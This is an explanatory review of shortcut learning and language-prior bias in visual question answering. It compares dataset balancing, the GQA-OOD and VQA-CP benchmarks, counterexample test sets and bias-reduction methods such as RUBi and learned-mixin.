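Goyal and colleagues, and later Hudson and Manning, tried to remove biases by balancing their datasets. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing can never remove every bias and that removing them all would be undesirable. Their first argument uses four training examples: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the set meets Gardner's condition. But a model can memorise the four pairs without learning what "not" means, and will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Preventing this would require balancing pairs of words as well, then triples, and so on. Once every combination is balanced, each input appears equally often with each label, so there is nothing left to learn.

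VQA v2 is an example of the first half of this problem. Because its images are paired, the question alone doesn't determine the answer, but the question plus one visual cue often does. Manjunatha and colleagues found the rule about leafless trees, for example, in a model trained on this balanced version. The second half matters less in practice, because nobody proposes to balance every combination. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether a useful middle ground exists. CLEVR is some evidence that it does, at least for coloured blocks, since its answers are roughly balanced and the image still determines every one.

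They also argue that people need defaults. A listener who hears that somebody received a gift assumes that the person was pleased, and is usually right. A model trained on equal numbers of roses in every colour would have no reasonable guess for the black-and-white photograph. Schwartz and Stanovsky would often prefer a model to abstain or ask for more information, but think a default is better than nothing if it has to answer. This argument supports keeping "roses are red" but gives little reason to keep the "Do you see a" rule, which mostly reflects the habits of crowd workers. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, such as associations between occupations and gender. Some of these match real employment figures, so being true of the world isn't enough to make a regularity acceptable.

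*Yin and Yang* (2015) gives a rough measure of how much accuracy is lost through balancing, by comparing models trained on balanced and unbalanced yes/no questions about clip-art scenes. On an unbalanced test, its best model scored 79.20% after unbalanced training and 72.80% after balanced training. But a blind model scored 78.90% after unbalanced training, so the lost points probably came mostly from knowing the test's answer patterns and are weak evidence of lost knowledge of the world. Kervadec and colleagues avoid the trade-off by leaving real-world tendencies in the training data and checking separately whether models can answer correctly when those tendencies don't hold.

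### Spurious for a given use

More recent work has moved towards defining "spurious" relative to a purpose. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024; journal version 2026) examined 287 papers and found that only 4% relied on a causal definition. The others objected to correlations that fail to generalise to new data (44%), are irrelevant to the task (36%), cause harm (28%) or are not ones a human would use (18%), and some gave several of these reasons. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects what a developer wants. They add that researchers who appeal to generalisation rarely specify which new data they mean. Without that detail, every correlation would be spurious, because none holds in every conceivable setting.

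*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) builds the setting into a formal definition. It divides the input into a core part, c, and another part, s. The part s is spurious if it adds information about the answer y in training but none in deployment:

s ⊥̸ y | c in training, and s ⊥ y | c in deployment,

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and "| c" means "once c is known". Let c be what a VQA model with imperfect vision can make out in the picture. In the original VQA data, the opening "Do you see a" adds information, because it suggests that the object is there. If the users are blind people asking about their own photographs, it should add much less, so it is spurious or nearly so. The usual colour of roses adds information in both settings and is therefore legitimate.

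This distinction, which Gardner's condition missed and invariance missed for clear photographs, has two awkward consequences. First, a florist who sells dyed blue roses would make the rose regularity spurious just by using the model. Second, if the picture is clear enough for c to determine the answer, nothing else can add information even in training, so neither regularity counts as spurious, however heavily a model relies on it.

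Other current definitions don't resolve this. *Probing the Probes* (2025) calls a feature spurious if it predicts a concept without being causally necessary for it, which covers both VQA cases. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature, and proposes one that compares features with each other. *UNMASK* (2026) defines spurious correlations in the data by informativeness alone, as any case where P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y) for an attribute A. It separately tests which of these attributes a trained model relies on, which may be only some of them. This second step matters more for a claim that a VQA model exploits bias, because a regularity in the training data does no harm if the model ignores it.

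### Equal scores, different rules

A model can learn to rely on a shortcut even when the image would have been enough. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that score about equally well on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source as the training data. They contrast this with cases where the shortcut raises the score, so the best-scoring models must use it, as with a skin-lesion classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. When training is underspecified, a model that uses the shortcut can score the same as one that does not, and arbitrary details such as the random starting values determine which one the procedure returns.

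To demonstrate this, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and the standard scores did not reliably predict which copies would do better. Reliance on a particular shortcut varied too. The team also trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are, and the versions' judgments correlated about equally well with human ratings (0.87 to 0.90). But the correlation between their gender associations for occupations and US employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

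Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, found something similar in VQA. They trained several models at once on GQA's yes/no questions, with a penalty that pushed the models towards different features of the image. The resulting models often gave the same answer while relying on different regions. Training three models this way rather than in the ordinary way raised the best overall accuracy only from 67.9% to 68.7%, but raised the best accuracy on rare answers from 66.5% to 72.5%. The comparison is somewhat generous because Teney and colleagues used the correct answers to pick the best model separately for each figure.

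Ordinary test accuracy therefore cannot show which rule a model has learned, and choosing the model with the highest score may favor one that relies more on a spurious feature. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that a class of simple models faces a trade-off between avoiding a spurious feature and keeping error low on data like the training data.

Standard scores give some information about behaviour elsewhere. For a larger classifier that D'Amour and colleagues tested, these scores had a correlation of 0.47 with scores on photographs of objects in unusual settings. But choosing between rules requires further information, such as an expert's knowledge of the task or labelled examples from the new conditions. In an experiment on tumour images, Teney and colleagues found that fewer than 1,000 labelled examples from a new hospital were enough to rank models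 almost exactly as the full test from that hospital did. They add that a good score under new conditions can also be accidental, and that the same model may fail when the conditions change again.

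## Evidence from questions with rare answers

If researchers know how common each answer is, they can score questions with common and rare answers separately instead of relying on a single accuracy figure. Kervadec and colleagues did this with GQA-OOD, a benchmark they introduced in *Roses are Red* and presented at a computer vision conference in 2021. It consists of validation and test questions from the balanced GQA dataset, sorted by how common the correct answer is, and leaves the training set unchanged.

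### How the benchmark picks out rare answers

Whether an answer is rare depends on the question: blue is unusual for a rose, and red is unusual for a violet. Kervadec and colleagues therefore start from GQA's question groups, of which the validation split has about 37,000. For each group they compute the normalised entropy of the answers,

ē = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log d,

where pᵢ is the share of questions with answer i and d is the number of possible answers in the group. The value is 1 if all the answers are equally common, and it falls towards 0 as one answer takes over. They keep only the groups below 0.9. Within these, an answer belongs to the tail if its count is at most α times the average count per answer, with α normally set to 1.2. The other answers form the head.

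Suppose a group has 100 questions about the colour of a mug. The correct answer is "white" for 60 of them, "blue" for 25, "green" for 10 and "red" for 5. The entropy of these shares is 1.03 and log 4 is 1.39, so the normalised entropy is about 0.75 and the group stays in. The average count is 25, which puts the cutoff at 30. "White" is then the only head answer, and "blue" falls in the tail although a quarter of the mugs are blue. A "rare" answer can therefore be little more than one that isn't the most common. Lower values of α are stricter. At 0.5 the cutoff is 12.5 and only "green" and "red" are rare, and at 0.3 only "red" is.

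The entropy filter is needed because every count in a perfectly even group equals the average, which would put every answer in the tail. The filter also gives GQA-OOD a larger share of open questions, such as those about colour, than GQA has. This is because a group with two possible answers passes only if the more common one accounts for more than about 68% of cases, and yes/no questions are easy to balance. About 51,000 validation questions remain, 17,163 of them in the tail. The smaller test split, which Kervadec and colleagues used for their main comparison of models, has 2,796 questions, 1,063 of them in the tail.

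The project's page, *GQA OOD*, provides the head, the tail and the full set as separate files in GQA's format. Anyone with a model trained on GQA can test it on all three without retraining it.

### Does tail accuracy respond to bias?

Kervadec and colleagues checked the measure by comparing two versions of BUTD, a detector-based model from 2018 that other researchers had found to pick up the biases of its training set. They trained one version on the balanced GQA training set and the other on the raw, unbalanced questions, and expected the two to differ in bias. The raw set is ten times larger, so they split it into ten parts, trained on each, and averaged the results.

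Overall accuracy was similar for the two versions, at 60.7% after balanced training and 59.8% after unbalanced training, a relative loss of 1.4%. On tail questions, the relative loss was 7.7% at the usual cutoff, 12.9% with α at 0.5, and 25.7% at the strictest cutoff, where accuracy fell from 24.6% to 18.3%. These relative figures slightly exaggerate the trend because accuracy starts lower on rarer answers, but the loss in percentage points also grows steadily, from 0.9 overall to 3.5, 4.3 and 6.3 at the three tail cutoffs.

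This is good evidence that tail accuracy measures something that overall accuracy misses, but weaker evidence that the model is guessing. A part of the unbalanced set contains fewer rare answers than a balanced set of the same size, so the model trained on it saw fewer examples of green mugs, and its training also pushed it more strongly towards answering "white". Either could lower its score on green mugs, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

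### What the models scored

Kervadec and colleagues tested seven models, including two blind ones, Question Prior and LSTM. Question Prior always gives the most probable answer for the type of question, using broader question groups than those that define the tail. LSTM is a recurrent neural network that reads the question. The table gives the test-split accuracy of the two blind models and of BUTD and LXMERT. The last column is the difference between head and tail accuracy as a percentage of tail accuracy.

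| Model | Uses the image | All | Tail | Head | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question Prior | No | 21.6 | 17.8 | 24.1 | 35.4 |
| LSTM | No | 30.7 | 24.0 | 34.8 | 45.0 |
| BUTD | Yes | 46.4 | 42.1 | 49.1 | 16.6 |
| LXMERT | Yes | 54.6 | 49.8 | 57.7 | 15.9 |

The blind models have the largest relative gaps, as expected, since they can rely only on the priors. The models that use the image have smaller gaps, but they all do worse on rare answers. LXMERT has the highest tail accuracy of the seven and still gets half of the tail questions wrong. When Kervadec and colleagues made the definition of "rare" stricter, the accuracy of these models kept falling, to about 30 points below their overall accuracy. Only an oracle model kept almost the same accuracy however rare the answer was.

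Small differences between models' tail scores are weak evidence, because with 1,063 tail questions each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Kervadec and colleagues observe that MMN, which combines program-like modules with a transformer, matches LXMERT on ordinary GQA at 59.6% but struggles more on rare answers. MMN scores 48.0% on the tail and LXMERT scores 49.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. LXMERT's drop from 59.6% on GQA to 49.8% on the tail is also weak evidence of trouble with rare answers, because GQA-OOD has more open questions, which are harder to guess. Comparing head and tail scores within GQA-OOD avoids most of this problem.

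The LSTM never receives an image, yet it correctly answers 24.0% of the questions in the tail, where answers are rare. Some questions offer two options, as in "Is the shirt brown or blue?", and a guess between them often succeeds. The wording may also contain hints that the question group does not capture. An answer can count as rare even if it is correct in a quarter of the cases, so a model that sometimes gives the second most common answer will sometimes be right.

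A rough calculation suggests how much guessing the other scores could contain. Suppose a model works out the answer to a share w of the questions, always correctly, and does as well as the LSTM on the rest. If b is the LSTM's accuracy, the model's accuracy is

w + (1 − w)b.

LXMERT's score of 49.8% on the tail implies that w is (0.498 − 0.240)/(1 − 0.240), or 0.34. Its score of 57.7% on the head implies that w is (0.577 − 0.348)/(1 − 0.348), or 0.35. The same calculation for BUTD gives 0.24 on the tail and 0.22 on the head. On these assumptions, both models work out rare answers about as often as frequent ones, and they score higher on the head because guesses are more often right when the answer is frequent.

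The assumptions are crude, because real models misread images and can combine weak visual evidence with a prior instead of switching between the two. But the calculation shows that a model could guess on two thirds of the questions and still have a gap of eight points, so a small gap alone is not reassuring. For example, three training methods meant to reduce bias narrowed BUTD's gap only by lowering its accuracy on both head and tail.

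GQA already had a measure related to bias, the distribution score, which compares the overall mix of a model's answers with the mix of correct ones. Lower scores are better. LXMERT scores 1.5 and Question Prior 55.6, but the blind LSTM scores 3.6, so a model can evidently give about the right number of "blue" answers without knowing which mugs are blue. Tail accuracy is harder to raise this way because each answer has to be correct for its own picture.

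### Labelling individual answers

Kervadec and colleagues also used answer frequencies to estimate how a model had arrived at each answer. If the model correctly gave a rare answer, they estimated that it had reasoned. If it wrongly gave a frequent answer when the correct one was rare, they estimated that it had exploited a bias. They classified all other cases as unknown.

The cutoffs for these labels are stricter than the one for tail accuracy. An answer is frequent if its count is more than 1.2 times the group's average, rare if it is less than 0.7 times the average, and borderline in between. Among the mugs, "white" is frequent, "blue" is now borderline, and "green" and "red" are rare.

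| Colour of the mug | Model's answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Green | "green" | Reasoning |
| Green | "white" | Bias |
| Green | "red" | Unknown |
| Blue | "blue" | Unknown |
| White | "white" | Unknown |

The last row covers the most common kind of correct answer. For LXMERT on the validation split, correct frequent answers made up 30.0% of all cases, correct borderline answers 6.3%, and correct rare answers 11.6%. The rule labels only the correct rare answers "reasoning", which leaves about three quarters of LXMERT's correct answers undecided.

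A follow-up question can sometimes help with such a case. Jaunet and colleagues showed their smaller variant of LXMERT a picture of a mirror and asked "Is this a mirror or a sofa". It correctly answered "mirror", but when they asked "Is there a mirror in this image?", it answered "no". In GQA, "mirror" is the correct answer to the original question 85% of the time, so they suspect that the model had guessed. The contradiction suggests that the first answer was weaker evidence of correct reasoning than it seemed, but it doesn't prove that the model guessed. The model may have had faint evidence of a mirror, enough to choose between two options but too little for a "yes".

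Kervadec and colleagues also measured how often a model gives a head answer to a question whose correct answer is in the tail. LXMERT did this on 25% of tail questions at the usual cutoff and on 42% when α was 0.3. So as the correct answer became rarer, LXMERT made more mistakes and gave common answers more often. This pattern would be expected if the model were exploiting the prior. It is more informative than a drop in accuracy, because that could come from errors of any kind.

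In a breakdown of the labels by question type, LXMERT seemed to reason on questions with two possible answers and to exploit bias on open questions and comparisons. Guessing could produce much of this pattern. On a two-answer question, a model that guesses at random gives the rare answer half of the time, and the rule counts that answer as reasoning whenever it is correct. On an open question with ten possible answers, a random guess would get the reasoning label only one time in ten. The result for comparisons has a further weakness, since only 1% of the tail questions are comparisons.

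Jaunet and colleagues, who included Kervadec, later used a stricter rule for bias. They estimate that a model exploits bias when it wrongly gives one of the 20% most frequent answers to a question whose correct answer is among the 20% least frequent. Suppose a group of 100 questions has ten answers, with counts of 40, 20, 12, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 1 and 1. Under the earlier rule, the first two answers are frequent and the last six, which cover 20 questions, are rare. Under the later rule, the first two are still frequent, but only the last two, which cover two questions, are rare. A model that gives the top answer when the correct one has a count of 6 is classed as biased under the earlier rule but undecided under the later one.

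The later rule makes each claim of bias more plausible and applies to far fewer answers. It also works poorly for small groups, since 20% of four answers is less than one. Any estimate of how often a model exploits bias therefore depends heavily on the researcher's cutoff, and neither paper gives an independent reason for its choice.

### Other causes of the same answers

A model can give a wrong but frequent answer because it failed to detect an object. Jaunet and colleagues describe a picture with a knife at the bottom and the question "Is the knife in the top part of the photo?" The model answered "yes" with more than 95% confidence, which the prior could hardly explain, because "no" is correct for 67% of similar questions. They traced the error to the object detector, which had missed the knife and so gave the model no information about its position. If the knife had been at the top,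 the same missed detection could have led to a wrong "no". Had the group's answers been slightly more skewed toward "no", the labelling rule would have classed that answer as biased, even though the detector caused the error.

Kervadec and colleagues' examples leave room for the same doubt. For the question "What is the man on?", LXMERT and the oracle model gave the correct but rare answer, "bridge". The seven other models that used the image all said "bike" or "bicycle", while the blind LSTM said "skateboard". Kervadec and colleagues take such examples as signs that most models rely on the usual context. But if the seven had been following the wording alone, one might expect some of them to say "skateboard" too. Their agreement suggests that something in the image influenced them, even if it misled them.

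For another question, about which kind of clothing is white, the correct answer is "glove". Only the oracle model, which uses human annotations, answered correctly. Five of the others answered "coat", one "jacket", two "long sleeved" and the LSTM "shirt". Coats are more common than gloves in GQA's answers, but they are also larger and presumably easier to detect. The frequencies alone can't show which of these differences led to the errors.

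A correct rare answer is also ambiguous, because a model can use shortcuts other than the prior for the question group. Suppose most men in a group of "What is the man on?" questions are on skateboards and a few are on surfboards. A model could learn to answer "surfboard" whenever there are waves in the picture. Its correct rare answers would then be labeled "reasoning", even though it had not identified what the man was standing on. Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, argue that VQA researchers had considered only shortcuts based on the question. They tested models on examples where simple shortcut rules lead to the wrong answer, and found that even the best models of the time did poorly. GQA-OOD can reveal reliance on waves only in pictures where waves suggest the wrong answer, and its construction does not select for such pictures.

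Finally, a model's accuracy over many questions is little help in judging any one answer. In the rough calculation above, LXMERT works out 34% of the rare answers and guesses another 16% correctly. About a third of its correct rare answers would then be lucky, but the scores would not show which. A user deciding whether to trust a particular answer can apply the model's tail accuracy only if they already know that the correct answer is rare. Jaunet and colleagues report that statistical comparisons of models had not given them concrete answers about the sources of errors, even when they broke the results down by question type. This was one reason they built VisQA, a tool for examining a model's behaviour on a single example.

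### When nobody knows what was common in training

Kervadec and colleagues could tell which answers were rare because GQA's questions are public. They also knew that the data normally used to pretrain LXMERT included material from GQA's validation split, and they removed that material before pretraining the model themselves. Outsiders cannot check or filter the training data this way for most mainstream vision-language models, whose developers either keep them closed or release only their parameters (Lin, Bai and colleagues, *OODBench*, 2026). An answer that is rare in GQA may be common in such a model's web data, which may also include the test questions.

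One substitute is to count words in a public dataset that resembles the hidden one. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, used the captions of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million images and captions from the web. Its makers intended it to resemble the private data behind CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text matches an image and supplies the vision encoder for many other models. For each pair of words, Qu and Xie computed the pointwise mutual information,

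PMI(c₁, c₂) = log [p(c₁, c₂) / (p(c₁)p(c₂))],

which compares how often two words share a caption with how often they would do so by chance. If "rose" were in 1% of captions and "blue" in 2%, chance would put both in 0.02%. If the actual figure were 0.01%, the PMI would be log 0.5, or −0.69, and blue roses would count as an unusual combination even though both words are common.

They then tested LLaVA-1.5, an older open model built on CLIP, and scored each VQA example by the average PMI of the word pairs in its question and answer. Accuracy correlated with this average at 0.62 on VQA v2 and 0.70 on TextVQA, a dataset about text in images. The relationship held even when LLaVA used OpenAI's own encoder, whose training data Qu and Xie could not inspect, which suggests that public captions can be a useful substitute for private ones. LLaVA also tended to answer "yes" when the things mentioned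 in a question often occur together, whether or not "yes" was correct, which is close to bias exploitation in the sense of the 2021 papers.

Qu and Xie's results for CLIP itself make it harder to separate poor perception from reliance on priors. They generated pictures of 200,000 pairs of objects and asked a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M to name one object in each. Its accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the 5% of pairs with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest. When they pasted a small picture of another object into ordinary photographs, the corresponding gap was 10 points. CLIP was choosing among labels for an image and had no question to guess from, so the frequencies in its training data had affected how well it recognised objects. If a vision-language model built on such an encoder misses a rare answer, the prior may have affected the encoder's output before the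 language model received it.

Word counts are an imperfect substitute for answer frequencies. People rarely state the obvious in captions, so "yellow banana" may be less common in captions than yellow bananas are in pictures. The counts also leave out whatever the language model learned from text. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) reduces the first problem by counting objects in a known pretraining dataset and selecting test images whose combinations of objects never occur there. This comes closer to testing questions that are strictly new, but each pretraining dataset needs its own test set, and the method can't be used if the dataset is secret.

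Lin and colleagues built OODBench without using frequencies. They used several CLIP-like models to score how strongly an image supports the name of an object in it, and they argue that this score rises with the PMI between the image and the name. Objects with unexpectedly low scores became candidates for the test. Those flagged by all the scoring models formed a hard set, those flagged by only some formed an easier one, and people checked the results. OODBench has about 40,000 yes/no items, and the ten vision-language models tested did markedly worse on them than on ordinary items.

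OODBench, however, defines an out-of-distribution object as one that has little to do with the main subject of the picture or has an unusual form. Such objects are often hard to see as well as rarely described. A drop in accuracy on OODBench is therefore good evidence that a model is unreliable on these objects, but GQA-OOD gives better evidence of whether the model was guessing, because OODBench has no list of common answers to compare the model's mistakes with.

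It may also be possible to recover frequencies from a model's parameters. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied facts such as the capitals of countries. They measured how well a simple linear formula reproduces the way a language model gets from "France" to "Paris". In OLMo-7B, a language model with public training data, the formula worked consistently for relations whose paired terms had occurred together about 1,000 times or more on average. They then trained a statistical model to estimate, from how well the formula worked, how often a term had occurred in training. The statistical model also gave reasonable estimates for a second language model with different training data, without further fitting.

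This could one day supply the missing answer priors for VQA models with open weights, but the estimates are approximate and come from text-only models. Merullo and colleagues also studied only facts and left looser associations, such as the one between pilots and men, for later work. "Bananas are yellow" is arguably closer to these associations. For now, researchers who test current models mostly rely on common knowledge of what is usual, as Alzahrani and colleagues did with their four-eared rabbit, which works only for regularities that people already know about.

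## Evidence from test sets with changed answer frequencies

GQA-OOD keeps the original training data and picks out rare answers in the test. An older approach also changes the training data, so that answers common in training are usually wrong in the test. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) introduced this approach with VQA-CP ("changing priors"). VQA-CP became the standard test of bias in VQA, and researchers designed many training methods to do well on it.

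### How VQA-CP changes the priors

Agrawal and colleagues built VQA-CP v2 by rearranging the existing training and validation questions of VQA v2. They grouped the questions by their first few words and their correct answer. For example, questions that begin "What sport is" and have the answer "tennis" form one group, and those with the answer "baseball" form another. They then put each whole group into either the training set or the test set, until the test set held about a third of the data. As a result, "tennis" became the most common sport in the training set and "baseball" the most common in the test set. The training questions contain 99% of the content words in the test questions, so the test does not mainly measure vocabulary.

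A model that always gives the most common training answer for a question's opening words scores 8.8% on VQA-CP rather than the expected zero, because the people who supplied the answers sometimes disagreed. Agrawal and colleagues reason that a model that answers for the "right reasons", by using the image, should still recognise black in the test even if "white" was the usual answer in training. On this view, a model loses accuracy on the test if and only if it relies on priors. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey, still holds that drops on VQA-CP "directly reveal the extent of shortcut learning".

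Every model that Agrawal and colleagues tested was less accurate on VQA-CP v2 than on VQA v2. SAN, a widely used model at the time, fell from 52.0% to 25.0%, and MCB, which had won the 2016 VQA challenge, fell from 59.7% to 36.3%. Neural Module Networks fell from 51.6% to 27.5%, even though they assemble a network of small modules for each question, which is close to the procedural definition of reasoning. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that these networks could still use the priors because an extra component encodes the whole question.

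The size of the drop is a poor measure of how much a model relies on priors because each pair of figures comes from two models trained on different data. The model trained on VQA-CP had few training examples in which "baseball" was the answer to "What sport is". The scores on yes/no questions are better evidence. SAN got 38.4% of these right and MCB 41.0%, whereas random guessing would get at least half. Poor vision alone would lower accuracy only to about half, so these models favoured the wrong answer, and the training prior is the obvious reason. Some of that bias may have been reasonable if the visual evidence was weak, as with the banana in poor light.

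### Two methods for reducing bias

RUBi, proposed by Cadene and colleagues, trains a VQA model alongside a branch that receives only the question. For each possible answer, the branch outputs a number between 0 and 1, which multiplies the main model's score for that answer before the loss is computed. In their illustration, the main model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.8 for a picture of a yellow banana. The branch has learned that bananas are usually yellow and raises this to 0.94, so the loss falls from 0.22 to 0.06 and the model learns little from the picture. When the banana is green, the branch lowers the probability of the correct answer, so the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20 and the model learns more. Cadene and colleagues remove the branch after training.

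RUBi raised the accuracy of BUTD, the detector-based model from the previous section, from 39.7% to 44.2% on VQA-CP v2. Accuracy rose from 42.3% to 67.1% on yes/no questions but fell from 46.1% to 39.6% on "other" questions, such as those about colours and objects. Cadene and colleagues' own base model gained more overall (8.7 points), but its accuracy on "other" questions stayed at 43.2%.

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, proposed the learned-mixin method. They first train a bias model that knows only the question's type, given by its opening words. If this model gives an answer probability b and the main model gives it probability p, training uses the combination

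p̂ ∝ p · b^g,

where g is a number, never negative, that the main model sets for each example to control how far to trust the bias model. At test time they drop the bias model and use p alone.

Suppose the bias model gives "yellow" 0.9 and "green" 0.1, and g is 1. If the main model rates the two equally, the combination already gives "yellow" a probability of 0.9, so the main model does not need to learn the prior. For the combination to favour "green", the main model must rate it more than nine times as probable as "yellow". In terms of Bayes' rule, the bias model supplies the prior and the main model supplies the evidence. Clark and colleagues justify fixing g at 1 in roughly this way, assuming that the biased features and the rest of the input are independent given the answer.

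With g fixed, BUTD's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 rose only from 39.2% to 39.9%. Letting the model set g raised it to 48.7%. But the model can then set g near zero, which cancels the bias model's effect and lets the main model learn the prior itself. Clark and colleagues added an entropy penalty to prevent this, and accuracy rose to 52.1%. They chose the penalty's strength using test scores, as earlier researchers had done, and called this an important caveat.

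### High scores from a reversed prior

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2020) argues that VQA-CP had become an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Agrawal and colleagues' split makes the answer frequencies in the test set roughly the inverse of those in training. For example, if the answer to a type of question is mostly "no" in training, it is mostly "yes" in the test set. Most published methods exploited this, deliberately or inadvertently, by steering models away from the common training answers.

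Two habits made the problem worse. VQA-CP has no validation set, so most researchers chose their settings on the test set, which favours settings that exploit the inversion, even if nobody intends it. They also checked performance on ordinary data only after retraining the model on VQA v2. Answers in VQA v2 are more balanced, so a method that reverses the prior has less to reverse and does less visible damage.

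Teney and colleagues demonstrated the problem with baselines that they say have no practical use. One reads only the first words of the question and guesses at random, favouring answers that were rare in training. Another uses BUTD's answers but always rejects its first choice. A third trains BUTD with an additional penalty for giving the correct answer a high probability when the question is paired with an unrelated image. The table gives accuracy on VQA-CP v2. For the last column, Teney and colleagues held out 8,000 of the training questions, so the priors are the same as in training.

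| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other | All | All, same priors as training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 64.7 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 72.6 | 31.1 | 47.0 | 52.0 | not available |
| Random guesses, inverted | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 31.8 | 24.4 |
| BUTD, first choice rejected | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 30.9 |
| BUTD, random-image penalty | 83.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 | 55.4 | 54.2 |

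The random guesser beats every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions without using an image. An unbiased guesser would get roughly half of the yes/no questions right, so a score of 83% shows a strong bias toward the answer that was less common in training, which raises accuracy on this test. A model that answers "yes" because "no" was common in training is still exploiting a regularity of the training data. High accuracy on VQA-CP therefore doesn't show that a model has stopped using priors.

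The random-image penalty has the highest overall score in the table, but it raised accuracy on "other" questions by only about 0.3 points. A weaker penalty showed some sign of a real benefit. When Teney and colleagues trained and tested on "other" questions alone, it raised test accuracy from 46.0% to 48.0% but lowered accuracy by about two points on data with the training priors. They recommend concentrating on these questions, where guessing rarely works, and testing the same trained model on data with and without the training priors. Researchers still aim to raise overall accuracy on VQA-CP. *Overcoming Language Priors for Visual Question Answering Based on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a new record of 71.33% with LXMERT, but that figure alone cannot show how much of the gain came from a reversed prior.

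### The same methods on rare answers

Kervadec and colleagues also tested the bias-reduction methods on GQA-OOD. Unmodified BUTD scores 40.1% on VQA-CP v2 and 42.1% in tail accuracy on GQA-OOD. The learned-mixin method changes these scores to 52.0% and 32.2%, and RUBi changes them to 44.2% and 35.7%. Both methods improve accuracy on VQA-CP v2 but reduce it on rare answers in GQA-OOD, and both changes are larger with learned-mixin.

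The scores come from separately trained models, since each benchmark has its own training set. Kervadec and colleagues also omitted the entropy penalty on GQA because accuracy was better without it, whereas the 52.0% comes from the version with the penalty. But omitting the penalty favoured the method, and a loss of ten points is far larger than the variation of about one point between training runs.

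In the example of bananas in poor light, discarding the prior raised accuracy on rare answers. Here that accuracy fell, so the methods probably damaged something besides the prior. Clark and colleagues suggest that their methods may in effect reduce the training data, because the main model learns less from examples that the bias model already handles. But a model also learns what mugs look like from pictures of white mugs, and it needs this to answer questions about green ones.

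The methods also do little to improve how a model uses the image. When g is fixed at 1, the combined model trains on the same images with the same kind of loss as before, and the prior moves into a separate model that the researchers then discard. If the remaining model can't distinguish green from blue, lowering its score for "white" won't help it choose between them. Avoiding the common answer is enough on a yes/no question, which has only one other answer, but an open question may have many rare answers. Kervadec and colleagues also kept RUBi's question branch at test time, and tail accuracy returned to 42.1%. They conclude that preventing a model from learning frequent patterns does not necessarily improve its performance on rare ones.

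### Shortcuts that use both the question and the image

RUBi and learned-mixin target biases in the question, but a model can also base its answer on a few question words combined with an object in the picture. Manjunatha and colleagues found their rule about leafless trees by looking for such combinations. They cut 300,000 patches out of photographs and sorted them by appearance into 1,250 clusters, or "visual words", such as stop signs or people eating. For each question, they drew the smallest box that held 30% of the model's attention and found the visual word closest to its contents. They then searched the question words, visual words and answers for rules, using a standard algorithm for finding items that often occur together.

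One rule linked "how", "many" and "letter" in the question and a stop sign in the image to the answer "4" in 71% of cases. Another linked "why" and "helmet" to "safety" in 77% of cases without any visual word, which suggests that the model might give the same answer for an unrelated picture. Such rules describe what a model tends to answer but don't show how it reached the answer. Stop signs do have four letters, so a model that counted them would also produce the first rule. The method also tends to miss rules about colour, because the network that compares the patches is fairly insensitive to colour.

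Dancette and colleagues searched the training data instead, so their rules do not depend on any particular model. They recorded the words in each VQA v2 question, the objects a detector found in the image, and the correct answer. They kept rules that matched about eight or more training examples and were right at least 30% of the time. This gave 1.12 million rules, about 90% of which combine words with objects. One rule answers "tennis" whenever the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. It is right for 98.05% of the 667 training examples it matches, but it fails on a validation question about which sport's field is in the background, where the answer is "soccer".

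VQA-CounterExamples consists of the 63,298 validation questions for which every matching rule gives a wrong answer. Another 147,681, which at least one rule answers correctly, form an "easy" set. All the models in the table were trained on the data named in the column heading. The last four are BUTD with and without bias reduction.

| Model | VQA-CP v2 | VQA v2, counterexamples | VQA v2, easy |
|---|---|---|---|
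| Question only | 16.0 | 11.6 | 58.6 |
| BUTD | 39.7 | 33.9 | 76.7 |
| BUTD with RUBi | 44.2 | 32.3 | 75.0 |
| BUTD with learned-mixin and penalty | 52.1 | 34.3 | 73.1 |
| BUTD with random-image penalty | 55.4 | 34.4 | 76.2 |

Methods that gained 4 to 16 points on VQA-CP raised or lowered accuracy on the counterexamples by less than two points. ViLBERT, a transformer with extra pretraining, outperformed them all with 39.2%, which suggests that broader training helped more than removing a bias.

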